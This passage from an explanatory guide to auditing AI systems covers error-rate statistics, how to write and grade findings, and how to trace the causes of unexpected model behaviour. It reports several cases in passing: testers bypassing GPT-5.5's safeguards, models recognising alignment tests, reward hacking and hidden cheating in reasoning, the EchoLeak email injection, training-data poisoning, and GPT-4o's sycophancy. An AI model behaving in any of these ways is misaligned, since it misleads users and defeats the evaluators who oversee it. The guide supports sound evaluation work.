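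> The auditors tested release 4.1 on the agency's public website from 5 to 16 October 2026. Of 600 answers in English, 18 were wrong (3.0%; 95% Wilson interval 1.9–4.7%), which is within the agency's limit of 5%. Of 400 answers in Spanish, 36 were wrong (9.0%; 6.6–12.2%), which exceeds the limit. Before testing, the auditors set the rule for comparing the intervals with the limit. They asked the assistant each question once, so these results do not show how often it would change its answer if asked again. An appendix gives every question, answer and mark, all exclusions, and the graders' error rates in each language.

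### These questions, or questions like them

An error rate can describe the questions on the test or the much larger set of questions that the auditors might have asked. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey et al., NIST AI 800-3, February 2026) calls accuracy on the test questions "benchmark accuracy" and accuracy on the larger set "generalized accuracy". The score may be the same for both, but generalized accuracy has a wider uncertainty interval because another set of questions might have been easier or harder. Two models can therefore differ significantly on a benchmark without any clear difference on questions of that kind in general.

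The 5% limit applies to whatever residents ask, so the auditors need the generalized figure, which is what the Wilson intervals above estimate. These intervals are valid only if the auditors drew their questions at random from a suitable larger set, such as the agency's past enquiries. If officials made up the questions, no formula can extend the result to questions from the public.

Answers also vary between runs. A setting called temperature controls how randomly a model picks its words, but even at zero the output can change, for example because of how the provider groups requests together. With several runs of each question, the uncertainty in the average score has two parts:

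variance = B/n + W/(nk)

Here n is the number of questions, k is the number of runs of each question, B measures how much the error rate varies between questions, and W measures how inconsistent the assistant is on the same question. More runs per question shrink only the part that depends on W. Auditors who can grade 600 answers will therefore get the most precise overall error rate by asking 600 questions once each.

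Counting repeated runs as separate questions makes a result look more certain than it is. Suppose the 600 English answers had come from 200 questions, each asked three times, and that B and W were equal. The answers would then give only as much information as about 300 separate questions. The interval would widen from 1.9–4.7% to about 1.6–5.6%, and the English result would change from a pass to inconclusive. Readers can't see this from the number of answers alone, so a report should also state the number of questions and runs.

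However, repeated runs also show whether an assistant fails on the same questions each time. An assistant that always gets the same 3% wrong is easier to repair than one that fails on a different 3% each time. Researchers at Princeton University tested 14 frontier models as agents, running each task five times, and found that reliability had improved much less than accuracy. They want NIST to make repeated runs a basic requirement. For the benefits assistant, a reasonable compromise would be to ask every question once, repeat a random subset, and report the repeats separately.

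The main addition in NIST AI 800-3 is a way to analyse both kinds of variation together, with what statisticians call a generalized linear mixed model. In a simple version,

log(p ÷ (1 − p)) = a + b

where p is the chance that the system answers a particular question correctly, a is the system's general ability and b is how easy the question is. The model treats the values of b as draws from a wider population of questions, so it can estimate performance on questions that nobody asked.

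Keller and colleagues applied the method to 22 language models on three benchmarks. NIST's *New Report*, which summarises the work, shows that on one set of difficult science questions the method gave accuracy figures similar to a simple average but with narrower intervals. The method also separated two tasks on which a group of models had scored about 83%. The models were more consistent from run to run on each question about tables of data than on each logic question, but their performance varied more across the table questions than across the logic questions.

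The narrower intervals depend on extra assumptions about how question difficulty varies. Evaluators should disclose these assumptions, and the method allows some checks of them. For a single chatbot with one answer per question, the extra work would probably gain little, and far more readers can check a Wilson interval. The method would be more worthwhile if the agency tested each new release several times on the same questions.

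### What zero failures can show

A test with no failures does not show that the failure rate is zero. If a system fails on a fraction r of questions, the chance that it gets through n independent questions without failing is (1 − r)ⁿ. A system that fails 5% of the time has a 7.7% chance of answering 50 questions correctly in a row, so 50 correct answers are weak evidence that a system's failure rate is within a 5% limit.

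To find the highest failure rate r that is reasonably compatible with n clean answers, auditors can solve (1 − r)ⁿ = 0.05. The result is close to 3 ÷ n, an approximation that statisticians call the rule of three. The upper limit is about 6% after 50 clean answers, 1% after 300 and 0.1% after 3,000. This limit is one-sided. The upper end of the two-sided Wilson interval is somewhat higher, at 7.1% for 50 answers, so the report should state which method the auditors used.

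A test large enough to find common failures can easily miss rare ones. If an assistant wrongly told one person in 10,000 that their benefits had stopped, a test of 1,000 questions would miss the problem about 90% of the time. If the assistant answered 100,000 questions a month, it would still mislead about ten people a month. After a test with no failures in 1,000 answers, an auditor can accurately report that result and add that the failure rate is probably below 0.3%, but can't claim that the assistant never makes this mistake.

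The arithmetic also assumes that the test questions resemble the ones the system will face, but attackers look for questions unlike those tested. Expert testers at the UK AI Security Institute found a single technique that bypassed GPT-5.5's safeguards on all the malicious hacking requests OpenAI had supplied. They used Codex to build a harness that kept applying the technique as the conversation went on. A tester who had tried a thousand simple requests without success could not have used the rule of three to exclude such an attack. The report should describe the attacks that failed and the effort behind them, but not use them to estimate a failure rate for attacks in general.

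Models can also behave differently when they notice a test. Apollo Research checked whether GPT-5.5 would deliberately do badly if it understood that a high score might block its release. OpenAI reports that the model kept answering correctly, scoring 99.6% to 100%. But in 52% of these samples, and in none of the comparison samples, its written reasoning showed moderate or stronger signs that it recognised an alignment test. The result is still mildly reassuring, and Apollo Research was right to publish both figures, because the scores alone would have made readers too confident that the model behaves the same way when it doesn't suspect a test.

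### When demographic data are missing

The auditors could separate the English results from the Spanish ones because they knew the language of every question. Separating results by race or disability would be harder, because residents don't usually state these when they ask a chatbot about benefits. New York's hiring audits must include a count of people whose category is unknown, but auditors may need to disclose more.

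Tomar (2025), in *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, studied audits that compare several ways of making a model fairer and recommend one. Using data from a large US census survey, Tomar hid the race and sex of some people from the fairness methods and checked whether the recommendation changed. It changed in 37.3% of comparisons. When Tomar kept all the data and reran the audit with a different random seed (the number that starts a computer's random choices), the recommendation changed in 53.8% of comparisons, so the first result does not by itself show that missing data make such audits unreliable.

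The two figures aren't perfectly comparable, because the reruns also used somewhat different samples of people. They do show that a report with only the first figure would blame missing data for instability that the audit had anyway. Tomar therefore proposes that audit reports disclose nine things:

1. every fairness method the audit could have recommended;
2. the rule for choosing between them, including how much accuracy the auditors would give up and how they break ties;
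3. which methods produce identical predictions, so that a change of name doesn't look like a change of substance;
4. how much the result changes between reruns when all the demographic data are present;
5. how many people have known and unknown demographic data;
6. whether the data are missing at random or more often for some groups;
7. gaps between combined groups, such as Black women and white men, beside the gaps for race and sex alone;
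8. accuracy for the worst-served group, beside accuracy for everyone;
9. which group is worst served, and how often that changes between reruns.

The eighth item would have revealed a poor trade-off in Tomar's own tests. One method narrowed the gaps in error rates between groups, but accuracy fell by 13.3 percentage points both for the whole population and for the worst-served group. The method made the model more equal mainly by making it worse for everyone, which would have looked like an improvement in a report that gave only the gaps.

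Tomar argues that the nine items are easy to report because they require no demographic data that an institution doesn't already hold. This seems too optimistic about the fourth item, which calls for reruns with complete data. Tomar could do these reruns because the survey recorded everyone's race and sex, and the hidden labels remained available for scoring. A real auditor could do them only for people whose details are known, and those people may differ from the rest. The last three items have the same weakness. Tomar also hasn't tested whether the list helps the officials who would read it.

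The first three items don't apply to the benefits assistant, because the auditors aren't choosing between fairness methods. The fifth and sixth would matter if the auditors invited residents to state their ethnicity after using the chatbot. If 30% answered, and people who had received a confusing reply were less likely to answer, the measured error rates could be too low for every ethnic group. The auditors should then report the response rate in each language and state that the error rates apply only to those who answered.

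## Writing and grading a single finding

The Spanish result, 36 wrong answers out of 400, shows that the benefits assistant exceeds its limit. The agency also needs to know why that happened, what it leads to and what to do next. Government auditors organise this information under four headings. The first is the criterion, which here is the 5% limit. GAO defines the condition as the situation that exists, the cause as whatever is responsible for the difference between the condition and the criterion, and the effect as what results from that difference. A recommendation usually follows.

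### The four elements and the recommendation

IDI's *Performance Audit ISSAI Implementation Handbook* (2026), a guide for national audit offices, illustrates the four elements with a finding that country X has too few psychiatric beds in most regions. The criterion is 0.43 beds per 1,000 inhabitants, which IDI attributes to the World Health Organization. The condition is a national average of 0.37, with 0.53 in the south-east and 0.04 in the north. The cause is that the country has no municipal or state mental health plans, so nobody considered how many beds each region was getting. The effect is that regions with few beds provide poor service and patients move elsewhere for treatment.

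The layout is clear, but the example has some common faults. Its headline is about "most" regions, while the condition gives figures for only two. The national average makes the shortage look mild, although the north has less than a tenth of the beds it should have. The lack of plans explains the uneven distribution better than it explains the national shortage, which might come from a lack of money. GAO suggests asking whether the evidence makes a reasonable and convincing case that the stated cause is the key factor, and here it does so only for the distribution.

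Recommendations should aim at the cause, according to GAO's *Report Content*. They work best when they are specific, feasible, cost-effective, measurable and addressed to someone with the authority to act. IDI warns against restating the criterion as a recommendation, as in "country X should provide 0.43 beds per 1,000 inhabitants". It also warns against too much detail, because auditors who prescribe every step take over the managers' job and start to look like consultants.

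GAO requires auditors to develop the four elements only as far as necessary to meet the audit's objectives, so not every finding needs all four. If legislators asked only whether the assistant meets its limit, the auditors could report just the criterion and the condition. They should then state that they did not look for a cause, or readers may assume that they looked and found none.

### A weak finding and its repair

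Suppose the agency's internal auditors examine what happens when residents report a wrong answer. They might write:

> Staff take too long to review residents' reports of wrong answers. The agency should review them faster.

Without a criterion, "too long" is only the auditors' opinion, and the agency can reply that it never promised anything quicker. Without a measured condition, readers can't tell whether the delays affected one report or all of them. Without an effect, managers who have other problems to fix have no reason to start with this one. The missing cause is probably the most serious omission, because without it the auditors can only recommend that the agency be quicker. Managers will send staff a reminder, which won't help if the delays have nothing to do with effort.

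A repaired version could read:

> The criterion is the agency's complaints procedure, which requires staff to review each report of a wrong answer within five working days. The condition is that staff reviewed 21 reports late (35%) out of 60 that the auditors drew at random from the 240 residents sent from January to June 2026. The cause is that only one employee has permission to open the reports. Nineteen of the 21 late reports arrived while that employee was on leave, and none of the 39 others did. In the eight late cases where the resident was right, the effect was that the assistant kept giving the same wrong answer until staff corrected it. The auditors did not establish how many people received these answers. The recommendation is that the head of digital services should give a second employee access by 30 September 2026 and publish the number of late reviews each month.

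GAO requires auditors to put a finding in perspective by relating the cases they found to the number they examined. In this example, staff reviewed 21 of 60 reports late. Because the auditors drew the 60 reports at random, they can say that staff probably reviewed about a third of all reports late. GAO also wants auditors to state any important doubt about the evidence beside the finding as well as in the chapter on methods, and it discourages adjectives that imply criticism, such as "alarming".

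Sometimes auditors can't measure the condition at all. If the agency had kept no record of when staff reviewed each report, the auditors could report that the agency has no way of knowing whether it meets its own deadline. IDI notes that a lack of information can be a finding in itself.

### When nobody has agreed on a criterion

The international standard for performance audits, which IDI quotes, requires auditors to identify their criteria and the sources of those criteria. AI audits often have no agreed source. For example, the agency limits wrong answers but has no rule on how often the assistant may refuse a question it could have answered.

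The auditors can first look for a claim the agency has made. GAO's *Conducting the Engagement* allows them to use a programme's stated goals as criteria. If the agency announced at launch that the assistant would answer 19 out of 20 questions about eligibility, it can hardly object when auditors hold it to that figure. But this method rewards organisations that promise little, a problem that also affects the Illinois law on frontier developers.

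A published norm avoids this problem because the agency didn't choose it. For instance, a national service standard might require government telephone lines to resolve 90% of enquiries at the first call. But if that standard was written for human staff, the auditors would have to argue that it also suits a chatbot.

Otherwise the auditors must set a threshold and justify it. Suppose the assistant receives 4,000 questions a week, and the agency's telephone line can take 200 extra calls. If everyone who is refused an answer phones instead, a refusal rate above 5% would overload the line. The agency might reply that only half of them would phone, which would raise the threshold to 10%. The agency can raise a useful objection like this only if the report shows the auditors' reasoning.

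The report should state which kind of criterion the auditors used, because an agency that misses its own target has broken a promise, while one that misses a threshold set by the auditors may not have broken any rule. When the threshold is their own, the auditors should write "exceeds the auditors' threshold of 5%" rather than "fails to comply". They should also report the measured rate so that readers can apply a different limit.

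### Failures of design and failures of operation

Many findings concern a control, which is a rule or check meant to prevent errors or catch them. GAO distinguishes deficiencies in a control's design, its implementation and its operation. Suppose the agency wants an employee to read 50 of the assistant's Spanish answers every week and flag the bad ones:

- The design is deficient if the check wouldn't work even when everyone followed it, for example because the employee sees only an English machine translation that hides the mistakes.
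- The implementation is deficient if the plan is sound but the agency set it up wrongly, so that the software sends the employee English answers instead.
- The operation is deficient if the employee skips weeks, or doesn't know the benefit rules well enough to spot a mistake.

The agency would need a new procedure in the first case, a software repair in the second, and supervision or training in the third. Auditors should look at the design first, because a badly designed control can't operate effectively. For example, an employee who read all 50 translations every week would still miss the errors.

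The late reviews in the repaired finding are a design failure, because a procedure that depends on one person never taking leave would fail no matter who held the job. The agency might prefer to blame the employee's absence.

Auditors need different evidence for each kind of failure. Auditors who lack operational or technical information can assess only how a company has designed its controls (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025, *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*). If they have seen only policies and organisation charts, they can report that the design looks sound, but not that the controls work.

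### What a grade measures

In certification, a nonconformity is major if it affects the management system's ability to achieve its intended results, and minor if it doesn't. The certifier must verify that the client has corrected any major nonconformity before granting the certificate. For a minor one, the certifier only needs to accept the client's plan to correct it.

A case in European Accreditation's *Question 35.10 Definition of nonconformity* shows how a finding's grade can affect certification. In 2018 or earlier, the Dutch accreditation body RvA examined a certifier's file on a client seeking a quality management certificate. The client's management review, a periodic meeting of senior managers, had left out two topics that the standard requires. The certifier graded this as minor because the quality department was dealing with both topics anyway. The client added the topics to its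 meeting template and received its certificate before holding a meeting that used it.

The submitter of the case to European Accreditation objected that the certifier had certified a client that demonstrably did not meet every requirement. The submitter argued that under the 2011 edition of the certification rules, breaking a requirement of the standard was enough to make a nonconformity major. European Accreditation replied that the grade depends on the nonconformity's nature and context, since organisations differ in what they want their management systems to achieve.

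The objection has some force, because most people who see a certificate assume its holder meets the whole standard. But if every breach were graded major, a missing agenda item would rank equally with a chatbot that misinforms thousands of claimants, and the grades would no longer help anyone set priorities.

A grade can therefore record either that someone broke a rule or how much harm results. The missing agenda items broke a rule but apparently harmed nobody. Harm can also occur when no rule is broken. For example, the assistant might correctly tell a claimant she is eligible but not mention the Friday deadline, and she might lose a month's benefit as a result. If no requirement covers deadlines, a certification auditor can record this only as an observation.

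The main scales differ in what they measure:

| Scale | What decides the grade | What depends on it |
|---|---|---|
| Major or minor nonconformity | Whether a breach affects the management system's intended results | Whether the client must correct it before certification |
| GAO's significance of a control deficiency | The size, pace and duration of its impact, its likelihood, and its nature, including any fraud | Whether the audit report must include it |
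| The ICO's priorities, from urgent to low | Risk to compliance with data protection law | How soon the organisation should act |
| Risk ratings in internal audit | Usually likelihood and impact | What managers and the board deal with first |

None of these scales reliably separates the breach of a requirement from the harm to the public. Even GAO measures impact by whether the organisation achieves its objectives, which may not include protecting claimants. The simplest remedy is to give each finding two grades, one for whether the auditee broke a requirement and one for how badly people could be harmed. The report should define both grades, since "high" and "medium" mean little on their own.

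### A finding for a frontier AI company

Gomez and colleagues include an invented finding to show how internal auditors at a frontier AI company might report to managers and the board. In the example, the company's incident logs don't keep enough of each conversation for investigators to work out what happened, and the company had deleted key data under its standard retention rules before the investigation. This makes it harder to analyse causes and improve controls, and makes a repeat more likely. The auditors rate the finding medium and recommend keeping data from flagged sessions for longer, perhaps 90 days. The entry also includes management's response, a deadline and the part of the company responsible.

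The recommendation addresses the cause, since the retention rules seem to have worked as the company designed them and the fault is in the design. The deadline and the named owner will help whoever follows up. But the table has no column for the criterion, so readers can't tell what required the company to keep more, or how much would be enough. It also doesn't show how many incidents the auditors examined. Gomez and colleagues describe their examples as illustrative rather than complete, so these omissions are forgivable, but a company that used the table as a template would repeat them.

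Two more sentences would fix most of this: "The company's incident plan requires it to establish the cause of every serious incident. In four of the nine incidents that the auditors reviewed, the logs no longer contained the conversation." (These figures are invented too.)

The medium rating is harder to assess because the finding has no risk score. In their sample risk register, Gomez and colleagues score the theft of a model by a state at 15 and the internal misuse of an unreleased model at 8. Medium might be right if the lost logs concerned spam, but it would seem too low if they concerned an attempt to make a biological weapon.

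### Favourable findings, side observations and shared causes

The English result belongs in the report as a separate finding: "Release 4.1 met the agency's 5% limit in English, with 18 wrong answers out of 600." IDI tells auditors to give credit where it is due, including for steps the auditee has already taken to fix a problem. GAO adds that other government bodies may improve by reading about what works. A favourable finding needs a criterion and evidence, like an unfavourable one, so "staff were helpful and committed" doesn't qualify. A favourable finding rarely needs to state a cause, unless the auditors know why something works and others could copy it.

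Auditors also find problems they weren't looking for. While marking answers, the benefits assistant's auditors might notice three transcripts in which the assistant asked claimants for their bank details. The audit covers only error rates, but it would be irresponsible not to report this. The Los Angeles County Sheriff's Department's instructions to auditors for its *Draft Report* include a heading for such cases, "Other Related Matters". The auditors should describe the three transcripts there, state that they did not search the rest for similar requests, and avoid grading the problem or estimating its frequency. They should also tell the agency without waiting for the report. GAO allows auditors to put control deficiencies that aren't significant to the audit's objectives in a separate letter, provided that the report refers to it.

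Several findings may also share a cause. Suppose nobody at the agency is responsible for Spanish content, and the auditors find that the Spanish help page is out of date, that complaints in Spanish go unanswered, and that staff test new releases only in English. If the auditors made three separate recommendations, the agency would probably fix the three problems but still have nobody responsible for Spanish content. A better report gives each finding its own criterion and condition, explains the cause once, and makes one recommendation about it. IDI accepts this arrangement, in which the report as a whole supplies the four elements.

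Each of the three problems might be graded minor alone, but the certification rules allow several minor nonconformities on the same issue to count as a major one, because together they can reveal a systemic failure. Auditors should have evidence of a shared cause before they combine findings this way, since three problems with Spanish don't prove that one vacancy caused them all.

### The Spanish finding in full

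The auditors of the benefits assistant don't yet know why its Spanish answers are worse. It would be tempting to blame a lack of Spanish text in the model's training data, especially since the supplier refused to show its records. But if the real fault were a badly translated document, the agency could spend a great deal on a new model and keep the errors. The auditors should therefore leave the cause open and recommend only what makes sense whatever it turns out to be:

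> Finding 2: Release 4.1 of the benefits assistant exceeds the agency's error limit in Spanish.  
> Criterion: The agency's rule allows at most 5% of the assistant's answers in each language to be wrong. An appendix defines a wrong answer.  
> Condition: From 5 to 16 October 2026, the assistant answered 36 of 400 Spanish questions wrongly (9.0%; 95% interval 6.6–12.2%).  
> Cause: The auditors have not yet established the cause. They could not examine the model's Spanish training text, as the scope statement explains.  
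> Effect: People who rely on a wrong answer may fail to claim a benefit they are entitled to, or may apply for one they cannot get.  
> Grade: The release does not meet the requirement. The potential harm is high, which in this report means that eligible people could lose a benefit. The auditors will review the harm grade after separately estimating how many people the errors affect.  
> Recommendation: The head of digital services should establish the cause and report it to the auditors within 60 days. Until the agency has shown that the Spanish error rate is within the limit, the assistant should tell users in Spanish that its answer may be wrong and how to check it with a Spanish-speaking member of staff.

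## Explaining unexpected behaviour and its cause

The finding on the benefits assistant's Spanish answers does not identify the cause of the errors. To find it, the auditors first have to check that the errors come from the assistant and not from their own test. They can then look for a cause in the system, and after that in the agency.

### Checking the test first

In its July 2026 guidance, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to debug throughout a test. They should read transcripts (especially those of failed runs and odd outputs), run automated checks, and compare their results with existing evidence. When they find a fault, they should document it, decide whether to rerun the affected part, and record what they did about it.

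Marking is usually the easiest thing to check. A second Spanish-speaking grader, who hasn't seen the first grader's marks, can re-mark the 36 answers marked wrong and a random sample of those marked right. Re-marking only the answers marked wrong would bias the result, because it could lower the error count but never raise it.

Errors caused by broken tools often follow a pattern. If the harness cut off long questions or garbled accented letters, the errors would cluster in questions that were long or had many accents. The International Network recommends small trial runs to catch such faults early. It also recommends that evaluators label each log as a debugging, development or final run, so that nobody later counts a trial as a result.

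A model's refusal to answer can be mistaken for a lack of knowledge. Evaluators can look for refusals by searching the transcripts for stock refusal phrases in every language they test, or by having another model label refusals and checking a sample of its labels against human labels. The International Network acknowledges that there is no robust way to avoid unintended refusals, so auditors can only find them and count them separately.

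Surprisingly good results deserve the same suspicion. They may come from contamination or reward hacking. For example, the model may have found a solution file left in the test environment or disabled a check it was failing. Cutting off internet access stops the model from looking up answers online. To check whether the questions were in the model's training data, auditors can add newly written ones of similar difficulty and see whether it scores lower on those.

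The system may also change during the test. A provider can alter the system's settings or misconfigure the template that turns a conversation into the model's input, and either problem may not be obvious from the total score. Evaluators should compare a few early results with published ones and investigate large differences. In a two-week test like the one of the benefits assistant, asking the same twenty questions every morning would at least help evaluators notice a large change.

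Finally, a model may behave differently because it recognises the test. The International Network asks evaluators to report any written sign of this and discuss how it could affect the results. It also warns that a model can recognise a test without saying so in writing. According to the AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening, so written signs will probably become less useful. A better check is to ask each question twice, once worded like an exam item and once as a resident would type it, and compare the error rates. Recognition is an unlikely explanation for errors concentrated in Spanish, but in a test for deception it would be one of the main explanations to consider.

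### Recording departures from the plan

Any of these checks may force the auditors to depart from their test plan. For each protocol deviation, their log should record what the plan required, what happened instead, who decided it and when, whether that person had already seen results, and which findings it might affect. An entry could read:

> On 9 October the agency's website was down for two hours. The auditors had planned to send 30 Spanish questions that afternoon and sent them on 10 October instead. The lead auditor decided this before anyone had marked an answer. The change could affect Finding 2, but the auditors know of no reason it would raise or lower the error rate.

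The timing of the decision matters most. Dropping those 30 questions after learning that the assistant did badly on them would have been a far worse protocol deviation, and readers might not be able to tell the difference without knowing when the auditors decided.

Auditors looking for a cause usually also have to run analyses they didn't plan, and the more comparisons they try, the more likely they are to find a pattern by chance. Suppose they compare the assistant's error rates for twenty benefits, with a 5% risk of a false alarm in each comparison. Even if the assistant handles all twenty equally well, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%, assuming the comparisons are independent. The report should mark such analyses as chosen after seeing the data, state how many the auditors tried, and treat any result as a hypothesis until tests with new questions confirm it. The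 comparison with the 5% limit is unaffected, because the auditors fixed it in advance.

### Reproducing the behaviour and testing causes

If the test isn't at fault, the auditors should try to reproduce the behaviour with the same release, settings and documents, and measure how often it occurs. Without that rate, they can't tell whether a change made any difference. If a chatbot gives a certain wrong answer in only 10% of runs, ten runs without that answer after a change are weak evidence that the change fixed the problem.

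The next task is to list rival causes. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, propose three groups. System factors are built into the product, such as training data, standing instructions and the software around the model. Contextual factors arise in use, such as an ambiguous question, a failed tool or a misleading document. Cognitive errors are visible flaws in how the system handled a task, such as overlooking or misreading a fact. The term does not imply a human-like mind. The framework is for agents that act through tools, but most of it also applies to chatbots that look things up.

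An alternative explanation is useful if it predicts something the auditors can check. If the assistant relied on an outdated document, the log should show the old text and an answer consistent with it. If it misread a correct document, the log should show the correct text and a wrong answer. If the search failed, the log should contain no relevant text.

Without such records, investigators may be unable to explain what happened. EchoLeak was a security flaw in the office assistant Microsoft 365 Copilot that let hidden instructions in an email extract private data. From public information, Ezell and colleagues could not tell whether Copilot had mistaken the hidden instructions for the user's request or had identified them as malicious and complied anyway. To find out, they would need the activity logs, the model's written reasoning and the record of changes to Copilot's defences. Auditors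 should ask the auditee to preserve such records on the day the unexpected behaviour appears, before routine deletion removes them.

Once they have the records, the auditors can change one factor at a time and measure the error rate. It is better to start from the faulty version and remove changes than to add them to the old version, because two changes may cause errors only in combination. Suppose an update combined two changes, and the error rate is 3% with neither, 3% with either one alone, and 9% with both. Auditors who add each change separately to the old version will see no increase and wrongly clear both. If they instead remove each one separately from the new version, the rate falls back to 3% both times, which implicates both changes. Asking what share of the extra errors each change caused would be meaningless here, since neither caused any without the other. When there are only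 a few suspected changes, auditors can test every combination, which for three changes means 2³ = 8 versions.

The report should then state how much of the behaviour remains unexplained, even if this is embarrassing, because leaving it out would suggest that the known cause accounts for everything.

### Trigger, technical cause and organisational cause

"The cause" of unexpected behaviour can mean three things. A trigger is the event that sets off the behaviour. A technical cause is the flaw in the system that lets the event have this effect. An organisational cause is the practice that introduced the flaw or allowed it to remain. For example, if an AI assistant quotes an abolished rule, the trigger might be the change in the law, the technical cause might be an outdated document, and the organisational cause might be that nobody was responsible for updating it.

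Ezell and colleagues describe a classification system that aviation investigators use to trace an accident from the unsafe act, through its preconditions and supervision, to the organisation. None of their own three groups covers the organisation, so an auditor who uses them should add one that does.

Auditors need different evidence for each kind of cause. Timestamps can identify the trigger, and experiments can establish the technical cause. To find out why nobody updated the document, auditors need interviews, approval records and job descriptions. An auditor who has only run experiments should report the organisational cause as unknown rather than write "insufficient oversight", which would fit almost any failure.

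### Why a model's own account is weak evidence

When an auditor asks a language model why it gave a strange answer, the model generates new text that fits the conversation. It has no record of the computation behind the first answer. If the auditor asks whether it relied on an old document, it may answer yes simply because that is a likely reply.

Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer. This is better evidence than an explanation given afterwards, because nobody has yet asked the model to justify anything. Ezell and colleagues cite research in which OpenAI's models reasoned openly about cheating on a test before cheating. They also cite evidence that written reasoning doesn't always match the process that produced the answer, and that penalising a model for reasoning about cheating can lead it to hide the cheating. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had found a substantial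 decline in how much its Astra model's written reasoning can reveal about potential misbehaviour. OpenAI has acknowledged that its results on scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own aims, depend on being able to read and trust such reasoning.

Auditors can still use a model's explanation of its behaviour as a lead. If the assistant's reasoning mentions a rule that the agency has abolished, they can search the log for the document that contained it, replace that document and ask the question again. If the answer changes, they can report that change as evidence of the cause.

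### How access limits confidence

Auditors can only test causes that their access to the system lets them examine. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, August 2026) ties the confidence of a causal claim to the investigator's level of access.

| Access | What investigators can examine | What they can report about the cause | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
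| White-box | The model's internal numbers (weights), training data and training records, as well as logs from its use | A detailed causal account, which may reach back into training | High |
| Grey-box | Logs, instructions, stored documents and tool records, but not the model's internals or training data | A partial reconstruction and a probable cause | Medium |
| Black-box | Inputs, outputs and timing | A pattern of behaviour, with any cause inferred indirectly | Low |

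In an invented case, a financial firm's AI assistant starts steering clients towards a fraudulent product. The company that supplied the model traces the behaviour to poisoned training examples, with high confidence. The firm finds that a suspicious entry in its document store doesn't reproduce the behaviour and that its policy checks ran as configured, which supports a finding of medium confidence. A regulator can show a harmful pattern using a substitute model but can't tell whether the fault lies in the model or in what people fed it, so its confidence is low. The firm's final report rates its confidence in each claim separately.

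Some evidence is also lost sooner than other evidence. The exact text that the model received is lost when the request ends unless someone logged it, while weights and training data last for years but are usually held by the developer. Investigators should therefore collect the shortest-lived evidence first. A regulator may also find that the developer has replaced the model since the incident. Dehghantanha and Homayoun want a verifiable, timestamped record that links each behaviour to the exact model version that produced it, but there is no such system yet that outsiders can rely on.

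The scheme works better as a ceiling on confidence than as a grade. A developer that has all the weights but runs no experiment hasn't justified high confidence, and Dehghantanha and Homayoun warn that methods for tracing behaviour to training data are often approximate. But grey-box investigators who can swap one document and see the error vanish may have better evidence than the "medium" in the table suggests. The low grade for black-box work should apply only to causes. The auditors needed only questions and answers to firmly establish that the assistant gets 9% of Spanish questions wrong.

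Dehghantanha and Homayoun call their workflow "a first scaffold, not a validated standard", and nobody has yet evaluated it on a collection of real investigations. An auditor can reasonably use the three levels, but should give the reason for each grade rather than cite the table as authority.

### Anthropic's three faults

AI developers sometimes publish their own explanations of what went wrong. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, from September 2025, covers several weeks when users complained that its Claude models had got worse. Anthropic found three overlapping faults.

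The earliest fault began on 5 August, when Anthropic's system started sending about 0.8% of requests for the Sonnet 4 model to servers set up for much longer texts. On 29 August a routine change in how the company spread traffic between servers made this far more common, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. About 30% of users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. Anthropic corrected the routing on 4 September, although the fix took longer to reach every platform.

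The second fault, which began on 25 August, occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. The third involved a compiler, the software that translates Anthropic's code for the chips that run it. Claude picks each word from a list of probable ones, and the faulty code sometimes left the most probable word off the list. A workaround from December 2024 had hidden this problem. Anthropic removed the workaround in August, believing it had fixed the root cause. The symptoms depended on unrelated operations and on whether engineers had switched on debugging tools.

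Anthropic's tests missed all this, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. The company admits that it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations and failed to connect the surge in complaints on 29 August with that day's traffic change. Its privacy controls also kept engineers from reading many of the failed conversations. The early routing fault would also have been hard to find by trial. With 0.8% of requests misrouted, someone who sent 100 independent requests would have had a 45% chance of never reaching a wrong server (0.992¹⁰⁰). The real chance was probably higher, because the system tended to keep each user on the same kind of server.

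Anthropic's causal reporting here is mostly good. It distinguishes the routing fault from the event that made it worse, and it describes the weaknesses in its own testing. It also reports the strength of its evidence for the compiler fault model by model. It confirmed the fault on Haiku 3.5, found user complaints about Opus 3 that were compatible with it, and could not reproduce it on Sonnet 4.

However, an outsider could verify very little. Users who had seen stray Thai characters could recognise the second fault, and the compiler's engineers received code that reproduces the third. The percentages come from Anthropic's own records. They count requests sent to the wrong server, not worse answers that resulted, so 16% is not an error rate. The postmortem also dates what seems to be the same code change to 25 August in one passage and 26 August in another.

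### OpenAI's sycophantic update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that made it flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive actions. The company changed the model's instructions late on 27 April to limit the damage and began restoring the previous version the next day, which took about 24 hours. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI first explained that it had focused too much on short-term feedback, an explanation the programmer Simon Willison called "relatively thin". OpenAI published a fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), on 2 May.

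According to this account, the update combined several changes, including better use of feedback, memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial alone, but together they "may have played a part in tipping the scales". One change rewarded the model in training for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

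The results of OpenAI's standard tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers had felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI's release checks included no test for sycophancy. OpenAI released the update based on the favourable results and later called this "the wrong call".

The organisational explanation is convincing, because OpenAI describes a specific decision, the evidence on both sides and what it got wrong. The technical explanation is much weaker. OpenAI doesn't report retraining the model without the thumbs-up reward, and it gives no figure for how sycophantic the model was before or after the update. It rightly calls this explanation an "early assessment", but many readers will remember only the claim that thumbs-up buttons made ChatGPT sycophantic.

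Anyone could observe the flattery while the update was live. After the rollback, outsiders could no longer query the updated model, and they had never had access to the reward signals. They could still confirm the behaviour from saved conversations, but they could not test its cause.

### Better accounts from 2026

A year later OpenAI investigated a less serious problem much more thoroughly. Its models had begun to mention goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after GPT-5.1 launched.

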